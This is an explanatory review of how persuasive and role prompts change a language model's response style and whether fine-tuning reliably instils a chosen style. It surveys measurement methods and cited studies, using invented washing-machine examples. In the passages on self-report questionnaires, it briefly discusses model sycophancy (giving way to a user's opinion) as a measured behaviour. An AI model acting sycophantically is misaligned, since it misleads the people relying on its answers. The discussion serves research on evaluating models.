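# Response style in language models: what persuasive and role prompts change, and whether fine-tuning instils a chosen style

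## What the two claims say

Response style is how a large language model words and organises a reply, including its tone, length, formality and rhetoric, as distinct from the information or advice in the reply. A large language model is a program that generates text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. The same model can answer the same question curtly, warmly, in the language of a legal notice or like a salesman. Users can change the style by changing the prompt, which is the text they give the model. Developers can also train the model further so that it uses a style without being asked.

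The variety claim is that persuasive prompts and role prompts make a model respond in varied styles. The reliability claim is that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on chosen examples, preferences or rewards) reliably gives it one chosen style. Both claims are too loose without a comparison for judging whether the styles are varied and the conditions under which fine-tuning should be reliable. Read loosely, both are easy to confirm. For example, anyone can tell a chatbot to answer as a pirate and see its style change.

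### How a model produces a reply

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. The model learns to compute these probabilities in pre-training, when developers train it to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. A model that has only been pre-trained does not yet answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

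Developers create an assistant by formatting text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and having the model complete the assistant's turn. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the assistant as a character. They propose that a model learns to imitate many people and fictional figures in pre-training, and that later training refines one of them. They find this account useful but are unsure how complete it is. A persona is the character that a model's replies express, whether it comes from a prompt or from training. The default persona is the helpful assistant that appears when nobody has requested a different role. Style is only part of a persona, which may also include opinions, interests and an invented life history.

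The dialogue often opens with a system prompt, standing instructions that come before the user's message. One of Lambert's examples tells the model that it is a friendly chatbot that always responds like a pirate. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes such instructions as persistent and higher in priority than the user's request. Several parties can write them. The company that made the model sets base rules, the company that builds an application adds its own, and users may save preferences, which rank lowest. Models learn this order of priority in training, and Neumann and colleagues stress that controlling the text of an instruction does not guarantee the model's behaviour.

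A model usually gives different replies to the same prompt because the software draws each token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are chosen. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the replies should be identical, but in practice they often are not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, whose size varies with traffic. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds long lists of numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference is enough to change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different token.

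### One question, four prompts

Suppose someone writes, "My eight-year-old washing machine won't drain. Should I repair it or replace it?" The table gives invented replies to that question alone and with three kinds of additions.

| Prompt | What the user adds | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Nothing | "Check the filter first, since a blocked filter is a common cause. If the pump has failed, a repair makes sense when it costs less than half the price of a new machine." |
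| Persuasion instruction | "Write a message that convinces my husband to replace it." | "Remember the flood in March? We can pay for a repair now and another by Christmas, or we can have a machine that simply works." |
| Persuasive framing | "Three engineers have told me no machine this old is worth fixing." | "Replace it. At eight years old, the machine is unlikely to repay the cost of a repair." |
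| Role prompt | "Answer as a retired repairman." | "Nine times out of ten it's a coin in the filter, so have a look before you spend a penny. Pump's gone? Fix it if the bill's under half a new one." |

The repairman's reply differs from the default almost entirely in style, keeping both the filter and the half-price rule. The content does change slightly, because "nine times out of ten" is a stronger factual claim than "a common cause". Persuasive framing hardly changes the tone, but it does change the position, meaning the side a reply takes on a question with more than one side. Researchers would therefore find a large effect if they scored only the recommendation and almost none if they scored only tone. The message to the husband differs from the default in style, choice of facts and whom it addresses. The user supplied its position, so it is not evidence of what the model would recommend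 if asked.

Capability, meaning what the model can get right, is also a separate matter. Answering in a repairman's voice does not necessarily make a model more accurate about pumps, and a wrong diagnosis can sound as experienced as a correct one.

People use "persuasive prompt" for both middle rows of the table, persuasion instructions and persuasive framing, which causes a good deal of confusion. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), a paper on persuasion between AI systems, distinguishes the AI as persuader from the AI as persuadee. A persuasion instruction makes the model the persuader, because it asks for text meant to influence someone else. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) counts any deliberate effort to shift people's beliefs, feelings or behaviour towards an outcome chosen beforehand as persuasion, and a persuasion instruction requests such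 an effort whether or not it would succeed. Persuasive framing makes the model the persuadee, because it is wording meant to influence the model itself, for example through evidence, emotion or (as with the three engineers) authority.

A role prompt tells the model to answer as a given person, profession or character. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that researchers use "role prompt" and "persona prompt" in conflicting ways. It also lists style instructions, such as a request for "a clear and curt paragraph about llamas". *PromptPrism* (2025) likewise puts roles, emotional wording and instructions about tone in separate categories. A style instruction names the style directly, whereas a role prompt names a character and a persuasion instruction names a purpose, so their effect on style is indirect. The variety claim is about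 these indirect effects.

### Where style shades into content

Scholars of style mostly start from a rough division between what someone conveys and how they convey it, as *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) puts it. *CoCoNUTS* (2025) counts vocabulary, formality, sentence length, the order of the arguments and a persuasive or critical tone as part of the "how". Layout belongs there too, because headings and bullet points are part of how a reply is organised, although Lambert treats them separately as format. *SCAR* (2024), a paper on choosing training data, also includes how surprising a reply's ideas are. On that definition, a role prompt that produced one odd idea in flat prose would add stylistic variety. Under the narrower definition, which covers only wording and organisation, it would add none, which makes the variety claim harder to satisfy.

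Style and content cannot always be separated. In another of Lambert's examples, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply is to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single quick run-through, picking the one or two points the audience should remember, and rest. Lambert offers the pair as a contrast of style, but the replies also give different advice. Elsewhere in the book he calls style "intertwined" with the information itself, as it is here. Warmth consists partly in saying certain things, such as that panic is a normal reaction, and a curt reply has to leave something out.

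One way to limit the problem is to compare texts with the same content. *Does It Capture STEL?* (2021), which tests whether programs can recognise style, uses paraphrases to do this. If texts about jobs tend to be formal and texts about drinks informal, a program can appear to detect formality when it has only detected the topic. Similarly, if an editor could rewrite one reply in the manner of another without changing the facts or the recommendation, the difference between them is style. If that is impossible, as with the presentation, both style and content have changed, and a study should report both.

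### The variety claim

Replies to the same prompt vary, so a difference between single replies to two prompts doesn't show that the prompts caused it. If someone asks the washing-machine question once with a repairman role and once with a schoolteacher role, and the schoolteacher's reply is wordier, the difference may be due to chance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) calls judging a prompt by one reply a sampling fallacy, because it attributes chance differences to the prompt. The study collects 100 replies for every pairing of 12 models with 10 prompts to estimate separately how much variation comes from the model, the prompt, specific combinations of the two, and repetition. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), on a different subject, similarly measures the spread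 over ten runs of one prompt separately from the spread over thirty versions of the prompt, which combine three tones with ten persona wordings.

The first condition for the variety claim is that, with the question and model held fixed, replies to different prompts differ more on a stated measure of style than repeated replies to the same prompt do. The size of this extra difference also matters, because with enough replies even a trivial one becomes statistically detectable.

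The variety claim also requires coverage, meaning that replies must spread over a wide range of styles instead of gathering in a few clusters. Replies to different role prompts can differ more than repeated replies to the same prompt without meeting this requirement. For example, a thousand role prompts might produce only three styles, such as folksy, pompous and chirpy. Replies in different styles would still differ far more than repeated replies to one prompt, so the comparison would wrongly suggest variety. A single outlandish role can also raise the average difference, as with one pirate among ninety-nine near-identical professionals. Researchers call the loss of differences between personas "persona collapse".

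### Three ways to train a style in

Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. Three post-training methods matter for style. The example used here is an appliance retailer that wants blunt, brief replies on its help line.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the retailer collects example replies in the blunt style, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce them, token by token. The customers' questions serve as context, and the model typically learns to predict only the replies.

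Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies. For each question, the retailer supplies a blunt reply marked as preferred and a padded one marked as rejected. Training makes the blunt reply more likely relative to the padded one, compared with the model's earlier state. Because training targets only this relative change, Lambert points out that both replies can become less likely, provided the rejected one falls further, and that some of the lost probability may then go to kinds of reply that appear nowhere in the pairs.

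Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need example replies, because the model generates its own. A scorer rates these replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle then repeats with new replies. The scorer is often a reward model, a second model that developers train on people's choices between replies, but it could also be a language model instructed to rate bluntness. In every case, the score is only a proxy for what the retailer wants.

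### The reliability claim

"Fine-tuning reliably gives a model one chosen style" contains at least four separate assertions, and each needs its own test.

1. The model learns the style. Its replies to questions that were not in the training data show the style clearly more than the original model's replies did.
2. The style holds when the conversation pulls against it, for instance when the customer is in tears, writes in long ornate paragraphs or keeps talking for forty turns.
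3. The style stays where the retailer intended. If the same model also drafts letters of condolence, those do not come out blunt.
4. Training brings no unwanted changes. The replies are as accurate as before, and they still include the warning to unplug the machine before opening the pump.

Testing whether the style holds requires deciding in advance who may overrule it. If a customer asks for a fuller explanation and gets one, that is a failure for a retailer who wanted bluntness in every case, but not for one who wanted it as a default. The test of whether the style stays put is also easy to confuse with the test for unwanted changes. Bluntness in a condolence letter is leakage, because the trained style has appeared in the wrong context. A missing safety warning is a change in something other than style, so it counts against the training even on the help line, where bluntness belongs.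 "Reliably" also means that the outcome is the same with other styles, other starting models and repeated training runs, so one successful model is not enough evidence.

A model could easily pass some of these tests and fail others, because training acts only on what the examples or scores contain. A few hundred short exchanges with calm customers can teach a model to be blunt, but if they include no long or tearful conversations, its behaviour in those is unpredictable. If no example shows a context where bluntness is wrong, the model can't learn from the data when to avoid it. Adding blunt examples from more kinds of conversation might help the style hold, but it might also encourage the style to spread to contexts where it is wrong.

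Training examples can themselves introduce unwanted changes. If the preferred replies in a DPO dataset are blunt and also happen to omit the safety warning, the pairs reward both differences, even if the retailer meant to reward only bluntness. An RL scorer that looks only for bluntness will likewise give full marks to a blunt reply without the warning. Marks and colleagues suggest that training on a reply also makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would have written it. A person who answers customers in five words may be efficient, or may be bored and careless, and training on five-word answers could strengthen either trait. Training that barely changes the model will avoid unwanted changes and leakage, but it will also fail to produce much bluntness.

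## How response style and its variety are measured

To compare two sets of replies, researchers have to give each reply a number or a label. Counting words and syllables is the cheapest method, using a trained model costs more, and having people judge the replies costs the most. Each method measures only some aspects of style, so the choice of method can determine whether a study finds a large effect or none.

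### Counting syllables and words

Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is to read from the length of its sentences and words. Rudolf Flesch published the best known, reading ease, in 1948:

Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text. "Check the filter before you change the pump" has 8 words and 10 syllables, so it scores 206.835 − 8.12 − 105.75, or about 93. "Inspect the filter before replacing the pump" gives the same advice but has 7 words and 12 syllables, so it scores about 55. The two longer words lower the score by 38 points, so the formula suits passages of about a hundred words better than single sentences. *Domain Regeneration* (2025) reports a reading ease of 50 for Wikipedia articles written by people and 39.5 for news articles generated by a Llama model, both within the range for college-level text.

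The formula ignores word order, sense and tone. "Pump the change you before filter the check" also scores 93. A model can raise its score by writing a full stop instead of "and", without using simpler words. Different formulas can also rank the same texts in opposite orders. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) compares simplified biomedical texts by two models with a human version. The human version is the hardest of the three by Flesch reading ease, but the easiest by the Dale-Chall formula, which uses a list of familiar words. Its Dale-Chall score is a US school grade of 9.4, against more than 12 for both models.

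*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) tested readability measures against human judgments on five English datasets. A count of difficult words matched those judgments better on average than any of the established formulas, and LLM judges (language models that score or compare replies) did better still. People's reasons for their judgments help to explain this. They mentioned vocabulary most often, but they also called an explanation elementary because it used an analogy, which syllable counts can't detect.

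Psycholinguistic word counts sort words by meaning or function. The standard program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), looks up each word in a dictionary with categories such as pronouns, negations and positive emotion, then gives the percentage of words in each category. A 40-word reply containing "glad" and "lovely" would score 5 percent for positive emotion, even if it complained that nobody was glad and that a lovely old machine had broken.

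Topic is a bigger problem than negation. A reply about a flooded kitchen will contain "leak" and "damage" in almost any tone. De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, warn that text meant to reveal a psychological trait also reflects topic, genre and the structure of the prompt, and that emotion words need to be compared with a baseline. The software they use compares the number of emotion words in a text with the number expected by chance. In a study of role prompts, the natural baseline is the model's default reply to the same question.

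### Classifiers and embeddings

A style classifier is a model trained on labelled texts, such as formal and informal ones, to label new texts. It can use cues that nobody thought to list, but it can only assign the labels it was trained on, so a formality classifier cannot detect sarcasm. It can also learn to recognise topic instead of style, and it may fail on texts unlike its training examples.

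A classifier's name can be misleading. When Belem and colleagues compared measures against human judgments of readability, a classifier trained to rate readability came last. They suspect that it put nearly every text in the same class because the texts were generally clear and grammatical. A related classifier for professionalism tracked the human judgments far better.

Style embeddings measure style without fixed labels. An embedding is a list of numbers that gives a text a position in a space, where distance can represent how much two texts differ. Developers train style embeddings to place texts by the same author close together and texts by different authors far apart, as Kim and Jurgens (2026) explain in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*. The embeddings also separate styles unrelated to authorship. When Kim and Jurgens had three models answer questions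 under combinations of 1,010 style instructions, replies to different instructions formed distinct clusters. Replies without a style instruction lay near those for "Use professional language only", while human answers lay near replies to an instruction to use short, punchy words.

An embedding distance might show that the repairman's reply is far from the default, but not whether the difference is in vocabulary, sentence length or humour. To address this, Kim and Jurgens train a decoder that turns an embedding back into a written style instruction, which a person can read and a model can follow. Topic can affect this method too, because an author's favourite subjects also help to identify the author.

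### LLM judges and human raters

An LLM judge can score almost any quality that a researcher can describe, such as how warm a response is or how much it sounds like a retired repairman. But features of the response that the researcher didn't ask about can also affect the score.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured this with pairs of answers that had identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. An unbiased judge of quality should call every pair a tie. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it chose markdown minus the share in which it chose plain prose. Four of the five judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and GPT-4o scored 0.10. The order of the answers had little effect. When one answer was padded, three judges favoured the longer version, by 0.24 to 0.44, while GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude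 Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. Soumik tested only judgements of quality, but judges rating warmth or persuasiveness may have similar biases.

More recent judges also respond strongly to length. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had people and three judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rate the verbosity of 25 models. The judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87 and the human ratings at 0.44, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The human ratings were so noisy that no measure could be expected to correlate with them much above 0.55, so the contrast is smaller than it looks.

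Judges have other biases that matter for particular comparisons. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that a judge may reward polite or emotional wording and references to experts, even fabricated ones. That would inflate the scores of replies to a persuasion instruction, which may well contain both. Judges can also favour their own text, although *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that this is hard to separate from a real difference in quality. Numerical scores can also cluster on a few values. On one dataset in the readability comparison, three values made up 81 percent of a judge's scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

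Researchers can reduce some of this bias by running each comparison in both orders, using a detailed scoring guide and choosing a judge from a different developer. In Soumik's tests, swapping the order and asking for step-by-step scoring raised one judge's agreement with human preferences by 7.5 percentage points, to 71 percent. Swapping alone cannot remove a judge's preference for markdown, because the same reply has the markdown in both orders.

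In a blind human comparison, people see two replies in random order, without knowing which prompt or model produced each, and choose, for example, the more formal one. Researchers often summarise these choices with an odds ratio, which is the odds of an event in one condition divided by its odds in another. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both conditions.

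For example, in Soumik's human check on 30 of the formatting pairs, two people chose markdown 57 percent of the time on average, which gives odds of 0.57 ÷ 0.43, or 1.33. The most biased judge chose it in 29 of the 30 pairs, or 97 percent, which gives odds of 29 ÷ 1, or 29. The odds ratio is 29 ÷ 1.33, or about 22, although the judge chose markdown only 1.7 times as often as the people did (97 ÷ 57). In a sample this small, a single choice can also change a large odds ratio substantially. If the judge had chosen markdown in 28 pairs, its odds would have been 28 ÷ 2, or 14, and the odds ratio about 11.

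Blind comparison by people is the best check on the automatic measures, but raters disagree and, like those measures, may respond to length or layout. Individual raters in Contreras's study agreed only modestly about the same reply, so the study relied on averages over a median of 37 ratings per model. Blinding can also fail when the style reveals the prompt, as in a reply full of "arr", for example. Choosing between two replies shows which is more formal, but not whether either is as formal as the user wanted.

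### Training and testing on the same measure

Any of these measures becomes less trustworthy once developers have used it in training. Suppose the appliance retailer generates 10,000 replies, fine-tunes a model on the 500 that a classifier scores as bluntest, and reports that the classifier's score has risen. If the classifier gives higher bluntness scores to replies that lack punctuation, the 500 replies will tend to lack it. The model will learn to leave punctuation out, and its score will rise even if customers don't find it any blunter.

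The classifier makes the same mistake on new questions, so testing on them does not solve this. The retailer needs a measure that was not used to select or reward the training data, preferably a blind comparison by people.

### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

Once each reply has a score, researchers can test whether different prompts produce different styles. The total diversity of all the replies is not enough to show this. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) illustrates why with two forests of 50 species each. The forests have the same total diversity, but every plot in the first contains all 50 species, while each plot in the second contains a single species that differs from plot to plot. Likewise, 50 styles in a pool of replies support the variety claim if each of 50 role prompts produced its own style, but not if every prompt produced all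 50 at random.

The intra-class correlation (ICC) distinguishes these cases by measuring the share of a score's variation that comes from differences between groups, here prompts. Suppose researchers ask the washing-machine question twice under each of three role prompts and record the average sentence length in words.

| Role prompt | First reply | Second reply | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 8 | 10 | 9 |
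| Teacher | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Lawyer | 14 | 16 | 15 |

Variance measures spread by averaging squared distances from the mean, with a correction for small samples. The variance within each role is 2. The variance of the three means is 9, but some of that is chance, because averages of two replies would differ even if the prompts had no effect. The chance part is the variance within a role divided by the number of replies per role, 2 ÷ 2 = 1, which leaves 8 due to the prompts. The ICC is 8 ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.8. If the replies had been 7 and 11, 10 and 14, and 13 and 17, the means would be the same but the ICC would drop to 0.38.

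The share of variation that prompts explain depends heavily on what researchers score. Haase and colleagues asked models to suggest uses for a plastic bottle and found that the choice of prompt explained 36 percent of the variance in the ideas' originality but only 4 percent of the variance in their number. Differences between repeated runs of the same prompt on the same model explained 11 percent and 34 percent, respectively. Neither score measures style directly, but the contrast shows that "prompts explain a third of the variation" means little unless the measure is named. The set of prompts tested also matters, since one outlandish role can raise the intraclass correlation (ICC).

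A study with one reply per prompt cannot calculate how much of the variation is due to chance. *Brittlebench* (2026) varies the wording of test questions but runs each version only once, so it treats its estimate of the prompt's share of the variation as an upper bound. More replies reduce chance variation, and more wordings of each prompt reduce the influence of any one phrasing. Neither removes an effect of the model, the temperature or the scoring method, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) stresses. For example, if the judge favours markdown, scoring a thousand replies will give a very precise but still biased result.

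### How many styles there really are

The variety claim also depends on how wide a range of styles the replies cover, which the ICC does not measure. One way to measure this range is to sort the replies into categories and calculate the effective number of answers, also known as the inverse Simpson index. It is 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + …), where each p is the share of replies in one category. The sum in brackets is the probability that two replies drawn at random are in the same category.

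If half of the replies are folksy, 30 percent are pompous and 20 percent are chirpy, the squared shares sum to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and the effective number of styles is 1/0.38, or about 2.6. The scale is easy to read because equally common styles give their exact count, so three give 3 and ten give 10. Rare styles add very little because the shares are squared, which is a drawback if occasional odd replies matter. If 99 replies are professional and nearly identical and one is in the style of a pirate, the effective number is only 1.02, although a simple count would find two styles.

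The index depends on the categories. Grouping lawyers and accountants as "professional" gives a lower number than counting them separately. The index also treats a lawyer and an accountant as no more alike than a lawyer and a pirate. Measures of coverage, clustering and dimensionality can account for how different personas are, and are more useful for large sets of them. Studies need to name their measure precisely, because *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) found more than 40 measures in use, under more than 60 names.

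### Getting the style that was requested

A model might change its style with every prompt and still not produce the one the user wanted, so control is measured separately from variety. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures control by asking models to rewrite texts. Rule-based formulas score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, which makes each text a point in a four-dimensional space. A request is a vector from the original text to the point the user wants.

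The steering error is the distance between the rewritten text and the target. Chang and colleagues split it in two:

- Miscalibration is the error along the direction of the request, divided by the distance requested. It covers changing the text too little or too much.
- Side effects, which they call orthogonality, are the error at right angles to the request, divided by the distance the text actually moved.

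Suppose a user wants a text to be 0.5 harder to read and no more formal, but the model makes it 0.4 harder to read and 0.3 more formal. The change in difficulty is 0.1 short of the requested 0.5, so miscalibration is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. The unrequested change in formality is 0.3 and the total change is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, so the side-effect score is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The steering error, which is the distance between the requested result and the actual one, is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32.

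The main test used 64 texts with 32 requests each. Every request changed three of the four scales, and unusual combinations such as "more formal but shorter" were as likely as common ones. The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for levels chosen at random. Larger models had lower miscalibration, but side effects remained high, with a median of 0.718 for Llama-3.3-70B. That model did worse when a request went against the usual pattern, for example harder to read but less formal (0.535), than when it followed the pattern (0.404). More detailed instructions, including one to change nothing else, did not solve the problem. These models date from 2023 to 2025, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

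The side-effect score can also be high when the model changes nothing that the user wanted left alone. If a user asks for equal increases in formality and length and the model increases only formality, part of that movement is at right angles to the request, and the score is 0.71. The median of 0.718, measured with three requested changes at a time, therefore mixes unwanted changes with incomplete ones. Requests that mentioned reading difficulty but not formality give better evidence of unwanted changes. In those cases, Llama-3.3-70B tended to raise both together.

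Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on two scales, reading difficulty and formality, requesting one change at a time. The table gives average results on texts outside the training data.

| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
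| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full steering error greatly reduced miscalibration but slightly increased side effects. The untrained model's side-effect score is misleadingly low, because the model returned the text unchanged in 13.2 percent of cases, and an unchanged text has no side effects. It stopped doing this after training. Training also closed the gap in side effects between requests that follow the usual pattern and harder requests that go against it, mostly because side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 on the easier requests, while falling only from 0.330 to 0.317 on the harder ones.

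The training reward was the steering error, so the model was tested on the same measure it was trained on. Testing on new texts rules out memorisation, but the model may still have learned to satisfy the formulas, for instance by lengthening sentences. The best-of-128 result has the same weakness because the best attempt was chosen using the same formulas. The experiment shows that training can change these scores substantially, but not whether readers would agree that the texts had become harder or more formal by the requested amount.

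### Where a model starts

An earlier benchmark, *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), tested how far prompts can steer a model's persona. It gave six small models a system prompt with one or more principles, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work", then asked them yes-or-no questions about whether they would make other statements about the same trait. It covered 32 persona dimensions, each in both directions.

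Miehling and colleagues compared every result with the model's answers when it had no principles to follow. This baseline limits how far a prompt can shift the model. If a model already gives the agreeable answer 90 percent of the time, a prompt can add at most 10 percentage points but could remove up to 90. On openness, one Microsoft model started almost at the end of the scale. With a single principle, Llama-3-8B moved by an average of 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it, on an index where 1 is the full range. The index divides each shift by the full range rather than by the room available, so some of this asymmetry may reflect where the model started. Miehling and colleagues also suspect that models are harder to shift in some directions even when there is room to move.

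The benchmark uses yes-or-no answers, so it measures what a model agrees to, but not how it writes. The few written replies in the paper change markedly. After being given a principle about ignoring other people's needs, Llama-3-8B replied "Yeah! I love to stir the pot" to a question about starting arguments.

### What models say about themselves

Many studies give models personality questionnaires designed for people. These are easy to give, and the answers are often consistent, but they predict the models' behaviour elsewhere poorly. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour on tasks adapted from psychology. The tasks measured risk-taking, stereotyping, sycophancy (a tendency to give way to the user's opinion) and two kinds of honesty. Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were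 statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

When Han and colleagues then told the models to be agreeable, the models rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. Giving the models a persona with high self-control likewise raised their self-control scores but did not reliably change how many risks they took in a card game.

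One objection is that broad traits predict particular actions only weakly in people too. Most of the same team addressed this in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They asked 11 models about their intentions for a specific task and then gave them the task in the same conversation. The average correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.40, similar to that in people, excluding the test of implicit bias, where a reverse relationship is expected. Broad personality questions still predicted almost nothing. When the task came in a separate conversation, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy, which suggests that the models had been following their own earlier answers. Persona prompts made the questionnaire answers more stable across conversations but did not make behaviour match them better.

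Another objection is that questionnaires for people ask about the wrong things. Contreras wrote 300 items about habits typical of language models, such as adding disclaimers, and compared 25 models' answers with human ratings of their replies. The average correlation was 0.09. Verbosity, the trait closest to style, had the highest correlation, 0.40, but models that described themselves as verbose did not reliably write more words (a correlation of 0.12). Relying on LLM judges would have made some self-descriptions look more accurate. For responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and organising replies, self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings and only 0.18 with people's, though this difference is tentative because the sample was only 25 models.

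These results show that a questionnaire cannot substitute for a model's replies. Role prompts may still change style, since sycophancy and risk-taking are decisions, and a model could sound far more agreeable while making the same ones. If a model scores higher on extraversion after a role prompt or fine-tuning, that shows only that its questionnaire answers have changed. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) still builds psychological profiles from questionnaires and leaves checks against behaviour out of scope. Researchers who want evidence about style can instead score ordinary replies, or have a model write a life story in character and test whether an independent model can recover the personality from the text, as in *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026). For traits that go beyond wording, they can also look at which options a model chooses.

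## Prompts that ask the model to persuade someone

A persuasion instruction, such as "Write a message that convinces my husband to replace it", may make a reply more forceful or simply longer. Those changes alone would hardly count as variety, because every persuasive reply would differ from the default in the same way. The claim that persuasion instructions produce variety requires different instructions to produce different rhetoric, such as repair statistics in one message and the story of a flooded kitchen in another.

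### Stronger wording, slightly longer replies

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, tested whether models can make the language of a text more or less persuasive. They had GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral rewrite short texts, including news excerpts, clickbait, election debates and appeals for charity. The prompts asked for rewrites of roughly the same length, half with more persuasive language and half with less. Three people compared each of the 2,697 rewrites with its original and chose the one with more persuasive language. The researchers then trained a scoring model on those choices and used it to rate rewrites of 200 new texts by five models. All five could make the language more or less persuasive when asked. When asked only to paraphrase, they made it less persuasive on average.

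The stronger rewrites tended to be a little longer than the originals and the weaker ones shorter, despite the instruction about length. Length accounts for only part of the effect, since the difference in length had a correlation of 0.39 with people's judgments, compared with 0.85 for the scoring model. It is less clear what else changed, because the stronger and weaker rewrites did not differ notably in readability, parts of speech or overlap with the original wording. People's choices matched the instruction less often for rewrites meant to be more persuasive than for those meant to be less persuasive, so models may be better at removing persuasive language than at adding it.

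### Emotional and rational arguments

Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind What You Ask For*, compared kinds of rhetoric instead of amounts. They gave twelve models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three types of prompt about controversial topics such as abortion, the death penalty and climate change. The baseline prompt asked for arguments to change someone's mind, the second type asked for emotional arguments, and the third asked for rational ones. The researchers ran each version of the baseline prompt 60 times per model. They used LIWC, the word-counting program, to find the percentage of words related to emotion and to thinking.

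Emotional prompts produced the most emotional vocabulary. With these prompts, LIWC's broad emotion category covered 11.02 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's words and 10.20 percent of Mixtral 8x7B's. Emotional prompts also produced more words for anxiety and sadness than rational prompts did. However, rational arguments contained more angry words than emotional arguments did, and in most models the baseline contained the most.

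Four researchers also read 517 replies to the emotional and rational prompts, a random tenth of the total, and looked for six principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. They counted a principle as present in a reply if at least three of them saw it. The examples in the table are invented.

| Principle | Example | Share of replies | More common with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social proof | "Half the street has replaced theirs." | 59% | Emotional prompts |
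| Authority | "Engineers advise against repairing a machine this old." | 45.6% | Rational prompts |
| Commitment and consistency | "You said in March that you'd never pay for another repair." | 41.8% | Emotional prompts |
| Liking and sympathy | "I know you hate laundry day as much as I do." | 27.1% | Emotional prompts |
| Scarcity | "The discount ends on Sunday." | 8.3% | Emotional prompts |
| Reciprocity | "I gave way on the sofa, so let me have this one." | 1.9% | No significant difference |

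The instruction affected the choice of rhetoric. With rational prompts, most models relied on authority and social proof, while emotional prompts produced appeals to past commitments and shared feelings. The models also differed from each other. With emotional prompts, GPT-3.5 used only commitment and consistency, whereas Claude 3 Opus combined that principle with scarcity and authority. However, the sample averages little more than 20 replies per model and type of prompt, too few to establish how any one model usually responds. Coding each principle as present or absent also favours longer replies, which have more room to include each one, and the study did not control for length.

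Comparisons with the baseline are less secure because the emotional and rational prompts stated the listener's gender and level of a personality trait, while the baseline prompt did not. Describing a listener as anxious might lead the model to use more anxiety words even without a request for emotional arguments. Replies to the baseline prompt also contained the fewest words related to thinking. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues suggest that asking for emotional or rational persuasion deepens the reasoning, but their design cannot separate this effect from that of describing the listener. The comparison between emotional and rational prompts avoids this problem because both included the description. The baseline prompt also asked for persuasion, so the study does not show how persuasive replies differ from ordinary ones.

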